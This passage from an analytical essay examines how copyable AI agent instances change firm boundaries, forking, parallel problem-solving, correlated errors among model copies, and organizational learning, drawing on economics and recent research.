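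Klein and Wieczorek expect the opposite in some industries. They argue that connecting software from different suppliers is costly when every pair of suppliers needs its own connection, because the number of connections grows as quickly as the communication paths in a team. With a shared protocol, a common standard for requests and replies, each supplier connects only once, so twenty suppliers need twenty connections instead of 190. A firm could then assemble a service from many small specialist suppliers instead of employing specialists itself.

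The buyer still has to check the combined result. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking one task as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

where k is the number of suppliers involved and q is the share of them whose results must agree with one another. The constants b and d set the price of each kind of check. The first term covers checks on each supplier's own work. It grows slowly if γ is below 1, which requires that the buyer can reuse tests from one task to the next.

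Suppose b and d are both 1 and γ is 0.5. Going from four suppliers to sixteen then only doubles the cost, from 2 to 4, if no results have to agree, but raises it from 6 to 68 if a quarter of the suppliers must agree. So the argument is much stronger for research reports, which a buyer can check one by one, than for a bank's accounts, which must all balance. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assume γ is below 1 rather than deriving it.

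They also recognize that AI makes it cheaper to coordinate inside a firm, which by itself would favor large firms. They think the outcome depends on how fast knowledge goes out of date. In logistics or routine transactions, where knowledge goes out of date slowly, they expect firms to grow. In law, medicine or software, a specialist can spread the cost of constant updates over hundreds of clients, so they expect large firms to buy more from outside.

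Patel's point about spreading training costs over thousands of copies suggests that this reasoning can also favor a large firm. A bank that runs ten thousand instances on tax law could afford to keep them up to date itself, while a web shop that needs tax advice once a year could not. Fast-changing knowledge therefore favors whoever has the most copies doing the same job, which may be a specialist supplier or a very large firm.

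Even the unbundling argument predicts some concentration. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few huge intermediaries to route work to many small specialists, and warn that these intermediaries could become gatekeepers. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, explain how this could happen even with open protocols. The company that runs the main agent can copy a supplier's function or change which suppliers the agent tries first. They illustrate suppliers' dependence with OpenAI's decision to discontinue its plugins, including one the software company Wolfram had offered since 2023.

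### Evidence from real firms

There is little direct evidence for either prediction. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for this market, say they have not tested their prediction against long-run data on firm size. As examples of small firms with a large reach, they cite WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it in 2014, and the image-generation company Midjourney, which earned an estimated $200 million with fewer than 40 people. But WhatsApp succeeded before LLM agents existed, and two famous successes can't show what happens to firms in general.

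Headcount is also a poor measure of how much a firm does for itself once model instances do much of the work. A company could halve its staff and still widen its range of activities by bringing work back from its suppliers. The concentration that Hadfield and Koh discuss could therefore occur alongside the smaller workforces that Klein and Wieczorek expect.

Klein and Wieczorek report that adding a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, often takes roughly constant effort. This is the main early sign from current agent systems, and it supports their claim about connections but not their harder claim about checking combined results. They propose recording how much engineering time each new supplier takes as the number of suppliers grows, and whether coordination costs per task stay stable. To find out whether firms' boundaries are moving,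 researchers would also need to compare what the same firms buy from outside before and after adopting agents.

Avalon-M1 is closer to a firm run by agents, but it is small and experimental, and the results on its structure do not show whether a real firm should make what it needs or buy it.

Li and Zhao go further than either side by arguing that AI will make the boundary between firm and market obsolete, because coordination will become computation inside a single system. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't test it. Computation also doesn't determine who owns the data or who pays when something goes wrong. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents coordinate through market-like rules. One company could own every agent in such a system and keep all the profit, so the firm's legal boundary would remain even with a market inside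 it.

### What stays scarce

Suppose the web shop and its main rival rent the same model at the same price. Either can run a hundred copies, so neither has better workers. If both use the model equally well, competition will force them to pass much of the saving on to customers. In Patel's example, Google has its own exceptional workers to copy, but most firms that use agents today rent them from a developer that also serves their competitors.

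Computing power is scarce in a different way. In Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that copied labor can grow as fast as factories build the hardware to run it, which pushes wages down to the cost of running a copy. Hardware would then limit the workforce, and a firm that wanted a million copies would have to outbid others for the machines. But as Hydari and Muzaffar point out, anyone can rent computing power, so it gives a firm little advantage over its rivals.

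They expect more lasting advantages from assets that are harder to obtain, such as proprietary data, trusted records and a licensed professional's approval. Patel similarly expects intellectual property to become the essence of a firm. He writes that General Motors might create the equivalent of Tesla's engineers but would still lack the millions of hours of driving data behind Tesla's self-driving model.

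A firm also needs an outside measure of whether its plans work. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes planning inside a firm as fast but liable to pursue the wrong goal. Profit and bankruptcy correct that planning slowly, and bankruptcy reveals very little about what went wrong because it is a single result for perhaps billions of decisions. But bankruptcy depends on what happened to the business rather than on what the planners believed.

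Branwen also explains why human firms don't evolve as organisms do. Evolution requires entities that copy themselves, differ from one another and face selection, and companies cannot copy themselves reliably. Patel's automated firms would remove that obstacle. But if one firm filled an industry with exact copies of itself, there would be little variation to select from, and if it took over the whole economy, it would have no competitors to reveal its mistakes. Patel accepts that firms will still need the market to check them.

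The same problem can arise in a single decision. A thousand copies of the web shop's chief executive could simulate next year's voucher sales and all reach the same forecast. If they share a wrong belief about what customers want, the error will show up only when the vouchers fail to sell.

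## What changes when a worker can be copied mid-task

An operator who starts a thousand copies from one briefing has to write the briefing first. Copying an instance partway through a job avoids this. In the double-charge example, the copies that wrote the repair and the tests both started with the forty files in their contexts.

### How a fork works

A model keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's documentation on prompt caching, Claude Code therefore resends the whole context each time, including its instructions, the earlier messages and the files it has read. The simplest way to fork an instance is to send that context twice, ending one copy with a request for a fix and the other with a request for tests.

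If the server started from scratch, it would have to process all forty files again for each copy. *DéjàVu* (2024) describes how servers avoid this. For every token, the model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to produce later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache, so it computes them only for new text. A fork can reuse the stored keys and values for everything before the split.

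A fork can reuse its parent's computation only if the two contexts match exactly from the first token. If something changes near the beginning, the server has to recompute everything after it. So Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* gives each fork the parent's instructions, tool definitions and history unchanged, and puts the new task at the very end. The website mythos.one reports that Claude Code has had forking on by default in interactive sessions since August 2026.

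A fork copies the context, but not the files, databases and people that the context describes. If the original has already emailed a customer, both branches have a record of the email and neither can take it back. Two branches can also overwrite each other's changes to the same file. Anthropic offers a setting that gives a helper its own copy of the code repository, but a branch that tests payments would also need its own test database.

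### What a fork costs

Suppose the forty files contain 2,500 tokens each, or 100,000 in total. Providers charge less for text that is already in the cache. The title of a blog post, *How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings*, gives the discount, so assume a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. Instead of a fork, one could start a fresh instance with a 2,000-token brief, but that instance may have to read some of the files itself.

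The table gives the cost of each worker's input, measured in new tokens. It leaves out the fork's short instruction, the text workers add as they go, and any surcharge for caching text. An agent typically makes a new request after each tool result, so even a modest job can take twenty requests.

| Worker | First request | Each later request | Total for 3 requests | Total for 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
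| Fork with all forty files | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Fresh instance with the brief only | 2,000 | 200 | 2,400 | 5,800 |
| Fresh instance that reads ten files | 27,000 | 2,700 | 32,400 | 78,300 |
| Fresh instance that reads all forty | 102,000 | 10,200 | 122,400 | 295,800 |

If the brief contains everything the worker needs, a fresh instance is much cheaper. If the worker needs all forty files, a fork is cheaper however long the job takes. If ten files are enough, a fork costs slightly less than a fresh instance over three requests but more than twice as much over twenty, because the other thirty files add to the cost of every request.

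Forks therefore suit short jobs that need most of the background. They also help when nobody knows which ten files matter, since whoever writes a brief has to choose the files in advance and might leave out the one with the wrong currency setting. The discount ends when the cached text expires, which happens after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the settings. The first request of a fork made after that costs 100,000 instead of 10,000.

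### Hiring, training and assigning work

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel describes today's firms as extremely limited by how fast they can hire and train talented people. Hiring is difficult partly because an employer usually has to choose a candidate before seeing them do the job. An operator of model instances can wait until one has, for example, traced a fault in a program, and then copy it. Advice on predicting performance from interviews is of little use to the operator, who instead needs a way to judge half-finished work. This can be just as hard when no test has passed yet.

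New employees also take up their colleagues' time while they learn, which is one reason that adding people to a late software project makes it later, as Brooks observed. A fork needs no teaching, but forks that have to coordinate still spend time communicating.

Copying also changes how an operator assigns work. The operator no longer has to ration the best worker, but must decide which context to copy and when. An instance that has just read forty files about payments is a good starting point for payment tests. A fresh instance would be better for designing the gift vouchers' artwork, because most of the payments context would be irrelevant and add to the cost. Operators still have a reason to match workers to jobs, but the match depends on what the workers have read rather than on differences in their ability.

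Copying also makes it harder to limit what a worker can do. A firm would not normally give a new tester all of the lead engineer's access, but in Claude Code a fork receives the same tools as its parent. A developer can give fewer tools to a helper that starts fresh.

### Trying several solutions at once

Research managers have long been able to pay several teams to try different approaches to the same problem. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memo for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force do this when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. He developed the argument in a well-known 1961 article.

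Forking makes the third condition much easier to meet. Human teams that start separately each have to learn the background, but an operator can have one instance do the shared reading and fork it only when the uncertain part begins. This makes a strategy used to develop aircraft practical for an ordinary software bug. For the double charge, one branch could give each payment a unique number, another could make the database reject duplicates, and a third could lock the order during payment.

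Suppose each branch has a 30% chance of producing a working repair. The chance that at least one of eight branches succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

This calculation assumes that the verifier accepts every working repair and rejects every faulty one. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, so one branch's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

Even a fairly good verifier lowers the figure noticeably. If it wrongly accepts one faulty repair in ten, each branch has a 30% chance of passing with a working repair and a 7% chance of passing with a faulty one. An operator who takes the first repair that passes gets a working one about 79% of the time. More branches can't raise this above 30/37, or about 81%.

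Independent attempts are harder to get from forks than from separate research teams, because forks share their weights and everything they read before the split. If eight forks each had a 30% chance of success but always failed together, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be 30%.

When both assumptions hold, the operator can also calculate how many branches to run. If p is each branch's chance of success, the nth branch raises the chance of finding a solution by

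p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Another branch is worth running if the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the value of a solution, exceeds the cost of running and testing the branch. For a solution worth fifty times that cost, the best number of branches is 4 if each has a 60% chance of success, 8 if each has a 30% chance and 16 if each has a 10% chance. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) likewise concludes that it is worth supporting more approaches when the benefits are larger or each approach is less likely to succeed.

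The branches can start in stages. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* points out that parallel work can be a very good strategy when early results greatly reduce the uncertainty. An operator could run four branches and start four more only if none of the first passed. The chance of success is still 94%, but the average number of branches falls from eight to about five, because the first four are enough 76% of the time. When the first four fail, the operator has to wait longer for a result.

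### Why branches are hard to rejoin

Splitting a context only requires copying it, but no general operation merges two contexts into one. Version-control software can combine two edited copies of a file if the changes are in different places. Contexts are harder to merge because each step responds to what came before. If one branch decided to round prices to two decimal places and another to three, the joined transcript contains both decisions and doesn't show which one applies. The cached keys and values can't simply be joined either, because the model computed them from each branch's own history.

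Operators can compare the branches and keep one, or ask for summaries and pass them to another instance. They can also join the full transcripts end to end, but this quickly uses a lot of tokens. If eight branches each add 20,000 tokens to the original 100,000, the combined context has 260,000. Eight 500-token summaries would add only 4,000, but they could omit something important. Forks in Claude Code return only a summary, according to mythos.one.

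A discarded branch may also have learned something useful. Suppose the branch that locks the order fails its tests but discovers that the payment company sometimes sends a confirmation twice. The operator keeps the branch with the working repair, but that branch's context doesn't include the discovery. When a firm cancels one of two competing projects, its engineers can still warn their colleagues about what they found. A discarded branch can't, so its findings are lost unless it saved them to a file or the operator reads its transcript. A sensible rule would require every branch to record what it found, including what didn't work, before it ends.

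### Letting branches share what they find

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem of merging by letting branches exchange information while they work. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest form of sharing, in which several instances use the same key-value cache and can read each other's text as it appears, even mid-sentence. The system adjusts the cache entries for position without recomputing them, so that each instance reads the others' latest text just before its own. The resulting combination is only approximate, but most of the models worked with it without extra training.

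With a 32-billion-parameter model, output rose from about 20 tokens a second with one instance to 36 with two and 69 with four. Instances can waste some of the extra text on duplicated work. When a random instance was asked every thousand tokens whether its work was redundant, it noticed duplication often but not always. Still, on 817 difficult math problems, teams reached higher accuracy than a single instance in the same number of steps.

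In long contexts, sharing the cache made the part of the computation that looks up earlier text take about 40% longer with two instances and twice as long with four. The method was also less reliable in long contexts, and the smallest models lost track of the task. It also needs special serving software and instances with the same weights, so it would not work for a team that mixes models.

Branches can instead pool their findings at intervals. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 separate attempts at a math problem increasingly rediscovered the same facts. In the paper's method, Collaborative Parallel Thinking, the model extracts short findings from each branch every 2,048 tokens, and the system adds them to a shared pool after removing duplicates. Once new findings are much rarer than at the start, the system starts sharing the pool with the branches.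 The method was more accurate than the alternatives for a similar waiting time, even counting the time spent extracting and sharing findings.

Accuracy depended on when sharing began. With a small model, the average branch solved 58.4% of problems from the 2024 HMMT mathematics tournament when sharing began after the rate of new findings had fallen to 40% of its initial level. It solved 53.1% when sharing began immediately and 53.9% when sharing was delayed until the rate had fallen to 30%. Sharing too early reduces the variety of approaches, much as crowd workers who saw the first suggested company names copied them.

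A model can also learn when to split the work. In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to act as an organizer that sends questions to workers and later requests their answers. Their training method, AsyncThink, rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping several workers busy. On one set of competition problems, the trained model matched the 38.7% accuracy of a majority vote over four separate attempts, and its longest chain of dependent steps was 28% shorter. On a number puzzle that required four different solutions, it found all four in 89% of cases, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

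That saving is in the theoretical minimum waiting time, not in measured time or total computing. Although each worker could write at most 512 tokens per question, the longest chain was nearly 1,500 steps, partly because the organizer and workers had to communicate. Chi and colleagues call the splitting step a fork, but each worker receives only a question and not the organizer's context, so the step is closer to briefing a fresh instance. The results therefore don't show that a model can learn when copying its whole context is worthwhile.

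### Whether a fork inherits a failing plan

People often keep investing in a failing project because they have already put so much into it, which organization researchers call escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, people put the most new money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Discarding branches should help, since a branch has no career to protect and ending it wastes only the computing already spent on it. But a fork also inherits the record of earlier decisions and the reasons given for them.

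*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model invested $10 million in one of two divisions, read how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million between the two. When the chosen division had done badly, the model gave it an average of only $4.65 million if the first decision had been its own, and $5.18 million if the prompt described that decision as a predecessor's.

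A fork is in a similar position to the model that made the first decision, because its context presents the decision as its own. A fresh instance with a brief is more like the newcomer. In this experiment, the difference between the two positions was small and in the opposite direction from Staw's result, so having the decision in its own history did not make the model more likely to stick with it.

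Other prompts produced the opposite behavior. When the model played a vice president who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. No comparison group saw the same business figures without the personal story, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that commitment can come from text in the context, and a fork copies all of that text. Developers who write elaborate role prompts may be giving the model a human weakness it would not otherwise show.

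Pairs of instances also did badly. Two peers who decided together escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. These figures may be unreliable. Barkett and colleagues report that the two groups gave one division average shares of 46% and 99%, but their overall average of 49% is impossible because the groups were almost the same size. The study also tested only one model, from early 2025. Other evidence is less favorable to models acting alone. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent.

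None of these experiments forked an instance or tested a mistake that nobody had noticed. In Staw's task, the model reads clear figures showing that the division is failing. Suppose instead that the instance investigating the double charge wrongly concludes that the fault is in the database. Eight forks made after that point may produce eight different but useless database repairs, even if they have no attachment to past spending. A direct test would plant such a mistake and compare forks made before it, forks made after it and fresh instances that receive only the original evidence.

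Until someone runs that test, the main guidance comes from practice. Anthropic advises developers who want an unbiased evaluation to use a helper that has not seen the previous discussion. An operator can also use Claude Code to return a conversation to a point before the wrong diagnosis, which no firm can do with an employee, but the operator has to suspect where the mistake was made. Using a fresh instance doesn't require locating the mistake, though in the worked example its first request would cost about ten times as much as a fork's if it had to read all forty files itself.

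## Whether more copies give more independent judgment

Organizations often pay two people to judge the same thing. Patients ask for second opinions, hiring committees vote, auditors check other people's accounts, and engineers install backups for critical machines. Each practice relies on the second judge or device getting right some of what the first gets wrong. A second human opinion takes another person's time, whereas an operator can get thirty opinions by paying to run copies of a model. Those opinions are less useful the more often the copies make the same mistake.

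### Juries that share their evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for deciding by majority vote. *Jury theorems* states his premises that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others and that all voters have the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the group grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors, 84% with five and 92% with eleven.

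In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) object that jurors see only a shared body of evidence, not the crime itself. In their model, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. If the evidence points to the wrong person in 10% of cases, the majority of a million jurors will still be right at most 90% of the time.

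People and model instances can both make the same mistake when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a server's clock is wrong, so its log shows a web shop's double charges starting after a software update when they actually started before it. A hundred engineers who read the log would probably blame the update, and so would a hundred instances. But copies of a model also share weights, so they may misread even good evidence in the same way.

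### How much a correlated copy adds

The correlation ρ measures how closely two workers' errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose n workers estimate a quantity, and their errors average zero and have variance v (the average squared error). If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of the n estimates has the error variance

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

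The average of m workers with uncorrelated errors has the variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many uncorrelated workers would be as accurate as the correlated group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many workers there are, m cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 2 workers count as | 8 workers count as | 32 workers count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 | none |
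| 0.1 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.719 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The correlation in the last row is an estimate from *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026). (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.) Bara made more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. Each instance read a memo about a fictional company and had to work out the company's total revenue. The memo gave one segment's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The memos were inaccurate, typically by about a tenth of revenue.

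A report could therefore be wrong because the memo was wrong or because the instance misread it. The figure of 0.719 is the correlation between the reading errors of instances that read the same memo, so 32 readings of a memo are equivalent to about 1.4 independent readings. Including the memo's own error, which all its readers share, Bara's figures imply a correlation of about 0.81, which makes 32 reports equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Averaging 32 reports instead of using one lowered the error variance by only 18%.

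The larger danger was false confidence. Bara had a program combine the reports as if they were independent and give a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it in 94.0% of cases. With 32 reports from the same memo, it did so in only 26.3%, because the program kept narrowing the range while the estimate hardly improved. With 16 reports, the range contained the true revenue in 40.0% of cases when they all came from one memo and 92.7% when each came from a separate memo.

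Suppose two reports agree on a yes-or-no question, and each source is right 70% of the time. The chance that the reports are right is about 84% if they are independent, but still 70% if the second is a copy of the first. An operator may not be able to tell which case applies from the reports alone. Bara tested a program that estimated the number of sources from how similar the reports' explanations were. Rewording the explanations changed its estimate by 1.4 on average, whereas quadrupling the real number of sources changed it by 0.04. The operator therefore needs a record of what each instance read.

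Bara used one small model, which was unreliable at arithmetic, and one kind of invented memo. The correlation of 0.719 is for that model and task, and it could be much higher or lower for another combination.

### Estimates and card games

Fermi questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models. Averaging answers from thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. By the effective-number formula, the thirty copies were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

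On any given question, the copies' answers varied independently, but around the wrong value, so averaging them removes the scatter but not the error they share. Part of that shared error came from a tendency in all 15 models to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, though this explained only about a sixth of the error that copies shared.

Discussion didn't remove the shared error either. After the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the shared error was almost unchanged. A manager who took that agreement as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled. Copies that revised without seeing any other answers gained at least as much accuracy as those that saw them. Raising the temperature in four of the models quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

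These were fairly small models that answered without extended reasoning. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested newer models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In their version, each player followed one of two conventions about what a hint means. The models read the opening rounds of 250 four-player games and inferred each player's convention, so every player had three observers.

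| For players who had received a hint | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The effective number here is the number of independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, who would all be wrong together as often as the copies are. This differs from the definition in the averaging formula. By this measure, the better model, Opus 5.5, gained less from extra copies than GPT-5.4-mini did, because its copies shared more of their remaining errors. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three others did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Letting Opus 5.5 reason at maximum effort used 13 times as many tokens per answer and made almost no difference.

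Shared errors can also help in some jobs. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a job fails only when both are wrong, as with a backup, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If it fails when either is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. So the correlated errors that make copies poor reviewers can be an advantage when the copies work on separate parts that must all be right.

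### Reviewers from other developers

An operator can seek variety by mixing models, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would produce a match one third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies.

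Shared mistakes matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the answer key and found that the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since some have a wrong answer that tempts almost any reader. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that apparent correlation shrinks considerably once the statistical model allows for differences in difficulty. After a similar correction, Beaumaster and Schrater found that difficulty explained most of the joint errors in Hanabi, but three copies of Opus 5.5 were still all wrong 1.66 times as often as difficulty alone predicted. Mixing four Claude models removed that excess, and the mixed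 teams were all wrong less often than teams of Opus 5.5 copies (7.5% against 9.0%), even though their members were less accurate on average.

In the Fermi study, teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those same models. But no mixed team did significantly better than a team of copies of the single best model. An operator who replaces copies of the best model with weaker models may lose more accuracy than the variety adds.

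Even a small correlation can ruin a claim of very high reliability. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use a simple model in which all voters share the same fate with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. If each voter errs with probability p, the majority's error rate cannot fall below

ρp

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to thirteen agents, each wrong 5% of the time, made 3.4 errors per million by voting. The agents ran on models from three developers, and the reported correlation between their errors was about 0.08. At that correlation, voting could not reduce the error rate below 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Either the shared errors were much rarer than this calculation assumes, or the reported figure is too optimistic. Patel and colleagues, who work for a company that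 sells agent systems, concede that voting cannot correct a bias that all agents share.

### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Redundant human teams are not fully independent either. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that different people will make different mistakes. A voting mechanism then picks the majority's output.

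Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They ran 27 versions of one program, from two universities, through a million tests each. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, they should fail together on one in a million. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input much more often than expected. The 1986 paper rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the program in the experiment (quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog).

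Extra versions can still be useful despite that result, since two programs can fail together more often than chance predicts and still do so rarely. But an engineer can't calculate the system's reliability by multiplying failure rates. Testing can't easily justify the multiplication either, because Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

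People also avoided the method because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Copies of one model have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so there is even less reason to assume that their versions are independent.

Beaumaster and Schrater found the same pattern in human judgments. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as independence predicts when labeling images, and 2.7 times as often when judging emotions in video clips or forecasting world events. For copies of the five language models, the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 18.6. The human results show that organizations have never had the fully independent reviewers that Condorcet's theorem assumes. The ratios don't show whether people or models are more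 independent, because the tasks differ and the ratio tends to rise with accuracy.

### Tasks that no copy can solve

One explanation for joint failures, which Beaumaster and Schrater trace to a 1985 paper on software by Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are harder than others. This also changes what an operator can expect from repeated attempts. The 94% chance that at least one of eight branches repairs the double charge assumes that each branch has a 30% chance on every task of this kind. An average of 30% could also mean that half of all tasks succeed 60% of the time and the other half never do. The chance of solving a randomly chosen task in eight attempts is then

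½ × (1 − 0.4⁸) + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.50

| Attempts | Solved if every task has a 30% chance | Solved if half have 60% and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

In this example, the attempts at any one task are independent. They look correlated across tasks because a failed attempt makes it more likely that the task is impossible for the model. After three failures, the chance that a fourth attempt succeeds drops from 30% to less than 4%. An operator who sees several failures in a row should therefore change the evidence, the tools or the model instead of running more attempts with the same setup.

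Majority voting among copies can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on each of two thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest, for an average accuracy of 70%. A large committee of copies would be right on almost all of the first group but wrong on almost all of the second, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The committee's overall accuracy would be about 67%, slightly below that of a single copy.

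### What makes a second copy worth asking

Copies share weights, but they can still help each other if an operator gives them different things to read. To investigate the double charges, one instance could read the web shop's database, another the payment company's records and a third the customers' bank statements. In Bara's experiment, the same model read 16 separate memos, and treating its reports as independent worked well, but the model had only a small overall bias. If it had always overlooked refunds, its reports on all 16 memos would have been too high.

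Different tools can help if they address the cause of the error. A calculator would probably have prevented some of the mistakes in Bara's experiment, because the model was bad at arithmetic. Fortuna and Bertalanič had a program multiply the numbers that models chose for their Fermi estimates, but the models had chosen the wrong numbers, and the error grew by about half an order of magnitude.

A fresh context may also help, because it leaves out any earlier diagnosis. Some human evidence supports keeping reviewers apart. In the forecasting data, people on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. People who had only received the same training showed no such excess. This evidence is only suggestive, because the teams may not have been random and a fresh instance still has the same weights. None of these studies compared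 fresh reviewers with reviewers who had read the earlier discussion.

An outside verifier provides a stronger check. If a program replays real payment requests and counts the charges, its result doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about the database. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that found models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without external feedback. But a verifier can only select among the attempts it receives. In the mixed-difficulty example, half of the tasks still have no solution, although the verifier prevents the operator from accepting a wrong one. Tests can also repeat a mistake in the code if an instance writes them from the same mistaken requirements.

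### Which forms of review survive

Keeping a backup in case a worker is lost works almost the same way with copies as with people, because a server crash has nothing to do with the weights the copies share. To guard against wrong answers, a team needs a different model, different evidence or a check against something outside the team.

Voting still helps with mistakes that vary from one run to the next. In one small test in the Fermi study, which involved guessing how many objects were in a container, pooling answers from thirty copies of a single model reduced its error by 21.7%. This was the study's largest gain, and it came where answers varied more from copy to copy. But a vote among copies justifies less confidence than the same vote among independent experts.

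Separate review still works if the reviewer does more than reread the work. A useful reviewer of the payment repair would start without the writer's explanation, read the payment company's records and run the repair against test orders. If the operator adds only the role prompt "strict auditor", the instance has new instructions but no new evidence.

Whether a second opinion from a copy is worth its price is something an operator can measure. The operator runs two copies on many tasks with known answers and counts how often both are wrong. If p is the error rate of one copy, the correlation is

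ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If two copies are each wrong on 10% of tasks and both wrong on 8%, the correlation between their errors is about 0.78, and the second copy is right on only a fifth of the tasks the first gets wrong. The second copy may still be worth running if a mistake costs thousands of dollars and a copy costs a few cents, provided that someone can tell which copy is right when they disagree.

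## How an organization learns when its workers do not persist

A firm can replace its entire staff over thirty years and still make the same product in much the same way, so some of its know-how must outlast the people who hold it. An agent team faces the same problem of retaining know-how after every task, because its instances are memoryless.

### Routines, memory and forgetting

The best-known account of how firms keep their know-how is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They call the repeated ways of working that survive changes of staff "routines". For example, when a customer of the web shop asks for a refund, a clerk checks the order, a manager approves any sum above $200, and the accounts department pays on Friday. A new clerk learns one part of this routine by working next to people who know the rest. Nelson and Winter argue that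 an organization remembers a routine mainly by carrying it out, so one that nobody uses for years may disappear even if a manual still describes it.

James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's 1991 article *Organizational Memory* lists the places that hold what a firm has learned: individuals, culture, work procedures, the structure of roles, the layout of the workplace, and archives outside the firm. Most of these have a rough counterpart in an agent team, but the team has no individuals who remember last week's work. A program can fix the procedures, permissions can define the roles, and the code repository serves as the workplace.

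Researchers measure how much organizations learn with learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to past output:

h = aQ^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units made so far, and h is the labor the latest unit took. The labor for the first unit is a, and b sets how fast the organization learns. With b = 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the labor per unit by about 20%.

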